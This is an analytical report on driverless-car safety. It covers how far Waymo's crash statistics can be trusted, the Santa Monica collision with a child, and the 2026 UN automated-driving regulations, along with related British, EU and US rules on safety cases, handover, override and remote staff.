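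*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND's *Driving to Safety* and two companies for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection applies to RAND's estimates of how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate precisely, but not to the result for zero deaths or the table above. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that aerospace researchers had addressed the same problem almost 25 years before RAND did. A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes a constant death rate, while Waymo keeps changing its software.

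### What the average leaves out

Waymo combines crashes from every version of its software. It defends this by saying that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain, and that studies of automatic braking also pool products from several manufacturers. The overall reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million miles, and it was the same at 220 million and 271 million. Since more than a third of the 271 million miles came in the first half of 2026, the recent software must have performed about as well as the older versions on average.

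A steady average crash rate could hide one bad software release. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has about 2.7 injury crashes in that time. A version that doubled the rate for a week would raise the total number of injury crashes from 183 to about 186, and the published percentage would hardly change. Waymo could probably detect the doubling within a few weeks by looking at the new miles separately. Outsiders can download the date of each crash, but they would have to estimate how many miles the fleet drove in those weeks.

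Rule-breaking is harder to see in a crash record because most violations hurt nobody. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, the school district in Austin had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. If each violation carried a 1 in 10,000 chance that the car would hit a child, the expected number of collisions from all 32 would be 0.003, so the crash record would look the same whether or not Waymo had fixed the problem.

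Waymo's chief safety officer replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. The number of encounters is relevant because it is needed to calculate a violation rate. The reply would be more persuasive if it included the rate for human drivers, five of whom passed the same bus as the Waymo in Austin in January. Even a low rate does not excuse a repeated fault that a company can correct across its whole fleet.

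The comparison also omits freeways, so it cannot be used to assess the California DMV's concern about cars entering closed lanes. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Koopman, quoted by Infobae, thinks companies can use such dashboards as public relations to play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo says its safety case, rather than its crash statistics, is meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough.

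The remaining objection is that Waymo is analysing its own data. The company publishes the list of crashes and the mileage behind its results, and journals have reviewed its methods. Federal law requires it to report the crashes, but it discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily, and IIHS had to rely on the same figures. An error in the mileage is unlikely to matter much, since Waymo would need to have overstated it more than fivefold to cancel the reduction in injury crashes.

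The written descriptions of crashes are a bigger weakness, because companies write them. Jang found 26 crashes in which contact-point data showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A language model that read the companies' narratives reached the same conclusion in only seven. Many narratives also left out facts recorded elsewhere on the form. In about 18% of the crashes in which an airbag inflated, the narrative mentioned nothing that would make the crash reportable to the police, so the model rated it as too minor to report. An outsider who relies on the narratives may therefore underestimate both how serious a crash was and how far the car contributed to it. Cruise, for example, left a lot out of its reports to NHTSA.

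### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the Waymo car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. She had minor injuries.

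Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company uses a similar model when deciding whether to release new software. Its statement did not give the modelled driver's reaction time or any other details of the calculation.

The claim implies that the modelled driver began braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car did, assuming both braked steadily at 7 m/s². At that rate, the car needed about 3.6 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the modelled driver needed about 1.3 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The driver therefore began braking about 2.3 m later, a distance the car covers in 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. It is quite believable that an attentive person would react that much later than a computer.

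The comparison is weaker on what happened before she appeared, because the modelled driver seems to start at the same 17 mph. If the car had been slower, the same braking distance would have been enough to stop it from any speed up to

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account published in March, places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 ft past the end of a 15 mph zone. The car was traveling below 25 mph but had left the 15 mph zone less than 2 seconds earlier. At 15 mph, it would probably have stopped before reaching the student.

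A careful person might have been driving even more slowly. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). If Waymo's modelled driver had been going 10 mph and braked over the same 1.3 m, the driver would have hit the child at under 3 mph. But the driver would probably have avoided her altogether, because a slower car also covers less ground before braking begins. These estimates assume she would have run along the same path.

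Waymo's defence is good evidence that the car reacted quickly, but it does not show that the car approached the school as carefully as a good driver would. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave, including how fast they drive, near schools at drop-off times. The NTSB's preliminary account confirmed the 17 mph but did not give an impact speed or a probable cause. No human override could have helped, because the car was empty and a remote worker became involved only after the collision, to call the emergency services and direct the car to the kerb.

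### Trust and the reasons for it

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the IIHS result "a key milestone for earning public trust". The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' crash record.

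In a 2024 poll by the American Automobile Association, only 9% of US drivers said they fully trusted self-driving vehicles, according to IoT World Today's *Waymo Data Hub Shows Just How Safe Self-Driving Taxis Are*. A person could believe that a Waymo is safer than most drivers and still not trust it fully, and the figure does not distinguish between companies. By mid-2024 Waymo had driven only about 15 million driverless miles in Phoenix, its largest market, compared with 92 million two years later, so the poll cannot show whether the later evidence changed anyone's mind.

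Riding in a driverless car may well make people more comfortable with it, but they learn almost nothing from their rides about how often it crashes. Over 100 trips of 5 miles each, the chance of avoiding an injury crash is about 99.8% at the human benchmark rate and about 99.97% at Waymo's rate. Riders may still learn how the car behaves near cyclists or roadworks. Surveys that compare riders with other people also cannot show that riding builds trust, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in them. A fairer test would offer rides to people chosen at random.

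Crash statistics give people better grounds for trust, but only in the outcomes and driving conditions they cover. Waymo's record justifies confidence that its cars are less likely than the average driver to be in an injury crash on the city streets where they operate. It does not yet justify the same confidence about deaths or freeway driving, and it cannot show whether the cars now stop properly for school buses.

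Unlike reassurance, honest disclosure sometimes gives people a reason to trust a company less. It is useful even to people who never read the data, provided that independent researchers can check it. Other companies disclose less than Waymo. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them because they did not publish their driverless mileage, so Waymo's record gives passengers no good reason to trust another company's robotaxi. IIHS president David Harkey said the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. His researchers had to discard hundreds of duplicate records and judge the remaining crashes one by one, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

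## The United Nations rules of 2026 on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. In many countries, a government authority will have to accept a manufacturer's safety case before the vehicle goes on sale, whereas US federal law leaves that judgement to the company. The rules deal in some detail with a person in the driver's seat but hardly cover remote staff, who are the only people able to help many of today's robotaxis.

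### One set of rules under two treaties

The forum, called WP.29, adopted a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement and a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement. Their technical requirements are almost the same, but their legal force differs. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, the 1958 agreement covers places where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they accept one another's approvals. The 1998 agreement also includes the United States, China and Canada. A Global Technical Regulation is a template, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that finds it cannot turn the template into law should explain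 why to WP.29 in writing.

The 1998 agreement requires a consensus of the countries voting, while the 1958 agreement requires only a qualified majority. The official session report, reproduced in *ADS* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, records votes for the Global Technical Regulation from Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

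A legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object to the UN Regulation, which will be number 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted instead that the rules would enter into force in about a month. The Global Technical Regulation, number 26, has been in the treaty's registry since the day of the vote, but it has no effect on manufacturers until a country writes it into law.

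China has already issued its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. Chinese officials had told the UN working party that their rule would follow the global draft but add more detail. For example, if the user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes while coming to a safe stop.

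### What a manufacturer has to show

The UN rules cover systems at Level 3 and above, in vehicles from cars to buses and heavy trucks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that a co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

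A manufacturer therefore has to convince an assessor that it has a working safety management system and that the particular automated driving system is safe. Auditors check the management system's procedures for finding and handling risks throughout the product's life. The manufacturer makes the argument for the driving system's safety in a safety case. Under the UN Regulation, the approval authority reviews this argument.

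The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover far more situations than a track, but its results are only as accurate as the simulated sensors and road users. The manufacturer therefore has to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. The draft of January 2026 also covered the qualifications of individual simulation staff, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, called too prescriptive. The Alliance also objected that the draft never defined how much validation is enough. This second objection is more serious, because a manufacturer could keep testing indefinitely without knowing whether an assessor would be satisfied.

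After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer has to report serious events quickly and broader trends periodically. The January draft used medical attention and towing as signs of a serious event. The Alliance pointed out that medical attention could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy, and that an automated car can need towing after minor sensor damage. It preferred the thresholds that NHTSA already uses for crash reports. Narrow thresholds would avoid many trivial reports but miss events such as Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes, which hurt nobody.

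The European Commission wants later versions to include measurements that give warning before a crash. In research that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, it tested such measurements on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a crash and a stretch of normal driving, each chosen at random, the distance to the vehicle ahead would correctly mark the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). That is accurate enough to show that a fleet's driving is becoming riskier, but not to warn individual cars, because crashes are so rare that nearly all the warnings would be false.

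The vehicle must also record data for investigators. A late amendment requires it to store camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. In the Tempe crash, these would have covered the whole period from when Uber's radar first detected Elaine Herzberg. In the Cruise crash, they would have covered about five of the seven seconds in which the car dragged the pedestrian, but not its final stop. A regulator can check the company's account against the recording if it requests the recording and watches all of it.

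### The competent and careful driver

The January draft required an automated system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver, whose record includes drunk and distracted driving. Suppose that such driving makes up 10% of all miles and causes 40% of crashes. The other drivers then crash at

0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67

times the average rate. A fleet with 20% fewer crashes than average would still crash 1.2 times as often as they do. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would pass this test comfortably, though only for the city streets it covers.

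British criminal law has long used the same phrase. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court applies this test to one incident that has already happened, with witnesses to describe it, whereas an assessor of an automated system has to apply it beforehand to situations that may never have occurred.

A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions two ways for a manufacturer to apply the standard. One is to compare the system with a reference driver, a mathematical model of how a good driver reacts. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule on automated lane keeping, includes such a model for when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774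 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Applied to a stationary hazard that suddenly appears in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, this driver covers 16.0 m before braking and 7.9 m while the braking builds up. By then the speed is 11.6 m/s, so the total stopping distance is

16.0 + 7.9 + 11.6² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 33 m.

If the hazard appears 40 m ahead, the automated car has to stop in time. If it appears 25 m ahead, the model driver would hit it at about 39 km/h, so the assessor could not fault the car for a collision at that speed or lower.

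This method gives a clear result that another assessor can repeat, but the result depends on the driver model. If the modelled driver took 1.5 seconds to start braking instead of 1.15, the stopping distance would grow by almost 5 m. Crashes with hazards that appear between 33 and 38 m away would be excused under the slower model but counted as failures under the faster one. A manufacturer free to choose the model could therefore decide how demanding the standard is.

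Comparing a car with a reference driver of this kind also tests only how the car responds after a hazard appears, which was the weakness of Waymo's defence in Santa Monica. The other approach in the British proposal is based on behaviour, so it could cover how a car drives before anything goes wrong, including how fast it passes parked cars and how much room it leaves cyclists. This approach is better suited to judging whether a car is "careful", but somebody still has to decide what speed is careful enough. It would be sensible for an assessor to require both approaches.

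Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs leaves the choice to manufacturers and treats no approach as better than the others. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they apply the standard and account for national differences. Critics on both sides consider this too vague. The Alliance said nobody can yet quantify the comparison, and wanted measurable criteria for particular driving situations instead. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supported the general idea but said a regulator also needs objective criteria to determine whether a vehicle complies.

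After the vote, British officials reported in an October paper that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. The guidance document may fill some of these gaps, but WP.29 will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The first applicants could therefore submit a safety case before the official guidance on its contents is final.

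### When a person in the car wants control

Level 3 systems need rules for handing the driving back to the user, either when the system reaches the edge of its operating domain or when the user wants to drive. The adopted text calls this deactivation. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, proposed several changes to these rules. The proposals also show where the current wording is weak.

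| Point | Problem with the adopted text | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| User asks to switch the system off | It could seem to require a handover whenever the user asks | Start only if the user is available to drive |
| Start of a handover that the system initiates | It is unclear when the procedure begins | A warning to get ready does not count as the start |
| Signs that the user is ready | It requires contact with the steering wheel and a gaze towards one relevant area | The user must be in a position to drive, look at the relevant areas and respond appropriately |
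| Films or games on the car's own screen | Nothing stops them automatically | Suspend them when the handover starts |
| User does not engage in time | The next step needs spelling out | End the handover and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, or resume automated driving if the user had asked for the handover |
| Transfer of the controls | There is no set method | Reduce the system's control gradually, and increase it again if the car becomes unsafe |

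The first change would deliberately limit the override. A user who wakes up and presses the off button would not get control until the system assessed them as able to drive. This is sensible for an ordinary handover, since the car can keep driving in the meantime. But a user may want control because the system has missed something, such as a closed lane, and the same software would then decide whether the user is fit to intervene. A sensor that wrongly reports an inattentive user could delay the override just when it is needed.

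The last change would let the system take back some control from a person who is already steering. Like the automatic pull-up in the F-16, this is meant only for moments of danger, but it carries the same risk as MCAS if the system is wrong about what is unsafe. The proposal would be safer if it limited how strongly the system may resist, so that a determined driver could still override it.

The change to the signs of readiness addresses a weakness that the Tempe crash exposed. A person can have a hand on the wheel without understanding the traffic, so requiring an appropriate response provides better evidence of readiness. An early warning also helps by giving the user time to prepare.

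In a robotaxi with nobody responsible for taking over, the concern is instead that a passenger might grab the wheel, if there is one. Inside Global Tech cites disabling the manual controls while the system is driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. That makes sense for a drunk passenger, but it also prevents a sober one who sees a danger ahead from taking control.

The January draft required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", a rule that would have applied to Cruise. The Alliance objected that emergency crews may be far away in much of the United States. A car left in a dark motorway lane could cause a second crash, and a person nearby who can see that nobody is underneath may have no authority to release it. The rule is still right as a default, as the dragging in San Francisco shows.

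### Remote staff and vehicles without controls

Regulation 185 mentions remote activities 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. Remote termination disables the automated features until somebody lifts the order. It is a power to restrict a vehicle, like the one Waymo used to keep its cars off freeways. A British paper also notes that the text does not require the car to record a remote termination, although investigators would want to know whether someone switched the features off shortly before a crash.

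The British paper proposes distinguishing remote termination from remote assistance, remote driving and fleet management, in which staff observe the vehicles. It also suggests rules for what a vehicle should do when the remote help it expects does not come, which was the main problem in the San Francisco power cut six months before WP.29 voted. A separate European Commission proposal would require a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Neither proposal is yet part of the rules, so an assessor could examine a company's safety case thoroughly without being specifically required to ask how many remote workers it has or how long its cars might wait for an answer.

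The UN rules do not require a vehicle to have a steering wheel or pedals. Many older UN regulations assumed that it would, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that expert groups therefore proposed 92 amendments to 88 of them. The amendments are meant to keep the rules on brakes, lights and other equipment usable for automated vehicles, including those without driver controls. Nobody on board a vehicle without driver controls can take over, so the UN requires the system to handle failures itself. The manufacturer has to show how it would do so, for example with duplicate equipment, equipment of a different design or a fallback that brings the vehicle to a stop.

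The drafting group has three more years to work on unfinished topics, including remote assistance, deactivation, signals to other road users, connectivity, data storage and monitoring in service. It will also consider whether to count animals as road users, which led some experts to ask whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The group's mandate, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. Robotaxi companies that rely on remote staff will probably have expanded considerably by then.

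### Britain, the Vienna Convention and the EU's AI Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses more on a person's legal duties than the UN rules do. Its safety principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The second aim is useful because a fleet could meet the first and still make roads more dangerous, for example by attracting people who would otherwise take the train.

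The Act distinguishes vehicles with a "user-in-charge", who may have to take over, from those without one. While the system is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. They lose this immunity if the vehicle signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. A journey without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, responsible for detecting and responding to problems. This puts a company in charge of the remote staff, whom the UN rules barely address. The Act also makes it an offence to withhold certain safety information from the authorities, which might cover an omission like Cruise's.

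The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic was written for human drivers. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. An amendment in force since 2016 accepts systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if either the systems comply with UN vehicle regulations or the driver can override them or switch them off.

Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, goes further by allowing an automated driving system itself to satisfy the requirement for a driver if it complies with the applicable technical rules and with national law on its operation. This applies only within the territory of the country whose law allows it. Each country can therefore still decide whether and where to permit driverless services, even with vehicles approved under Regulation 185. The United States is not a party to the convention.

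Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the principle that people should be able to override a safety-critical machine. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely with a button or similar control, and remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much. These requirements cover two of the ICRC's three conditions, awareness and a means to intervene. The third, enough time, is arguably part of effective oversight.

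However, Article 14 does not apply directly to road vehicles. Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of its requirements. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take those requirements, including Article 14, into account when it makes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. The Commission could use this to demand better oversight by remote staff, but a robotaxi passenger cannot rely on Article 14 to demand a stop button.

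### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after sale, through investigations and recalls. Federal law requires safety standards to be objective so that a company can determine whether it complies. A requirement to drive like a careful person does not fit this system, which suits standards that set speeds and track tests, such as the one for automatic emergency braking. The Alliance supported the global regulation but said that its rules on safety management and safety cases go beyond what federal vehicle standards normally cover.

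Voting for the regulation in Geneva therefore changed little on American roads. Two days later, NHTSA dropped its proposed voluntary programme. It is now updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash. The public can comment until 31 July 2027. The guidance could encourage companies to prepare a safety case, but NHTSA could not recall a vehicle merely because the company had ignored the guidance.

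States fill part of the gap, since they control licences and the use of roads. California requires permits and a safety case, and it was able to bar Waymo from freeways. A Texas law passed in 2025 also requires authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, but the state grants it largely on the company's own statements that it meets the conditions. In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 52% of American adults wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how driverless vehicles may use local roads, and 21% did not. Many local governments have less power than that because their states have reserved the decision.

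### Whether the rules give people reason to trust

According to UN News, the rules are meant to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public. Consumer Reports warned that without independent review, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough.

More pass-or-fail tests would not remove the need for such arguments. A system that fails a certain manoeuvre one time in ten would still pass 20 test runs in a row with a probability of

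0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

A system that fails one time in a hundred is far too unreliable for a manoeuvre that cars perform every day, yet it would pass the tests 82% of the time. Manufacturers can also tune their software to tests they know in advance. Tests cannot show that serious failures are rare enough, but they are good at catching gross failures, so the rules would be stronger with a fixed set that every system must pass before anyone reads its safety case.

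The public seems to want such tests. In the 2024 survey, 79% of adults supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles can detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver. But most of Waymo's recent recalls involved cars that detected the hazard and then responded wrongly. A test limited to vision would have missed those faults, whereas a safety case at least lets an assessor ask what the car does when two of its aims conflict.

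Some newer systems may make that question harder to answer. Japan has asked the UN group to consider systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan acknowledges in its paper that people have limited insight into how such a model decides, and that accident investigators may struggle to find the cause of a mistake. If the software has no separate parts for recognising an officer, understanding the signal and obeying it, a manufacturer cannot easily support separate claims that the car does each of these things. The manufacturer then has to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle.

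The criticism about self-attestation applies much more to the United States than to countries that use the UN Regulation, where an authority has to review the safety case. But those countries also accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can apply wherever it expects the easiest review. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked during the drafting whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to those that only receive an approval, and British officials replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. If one authority would find a serious gap in a safety case 90% of the time and another only half the time, the weaker one could determine which vehicles drive in both countries. The European Commission has proposed more uniform safety management audits, which would help if they also raised the standard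 of the weakest audits.
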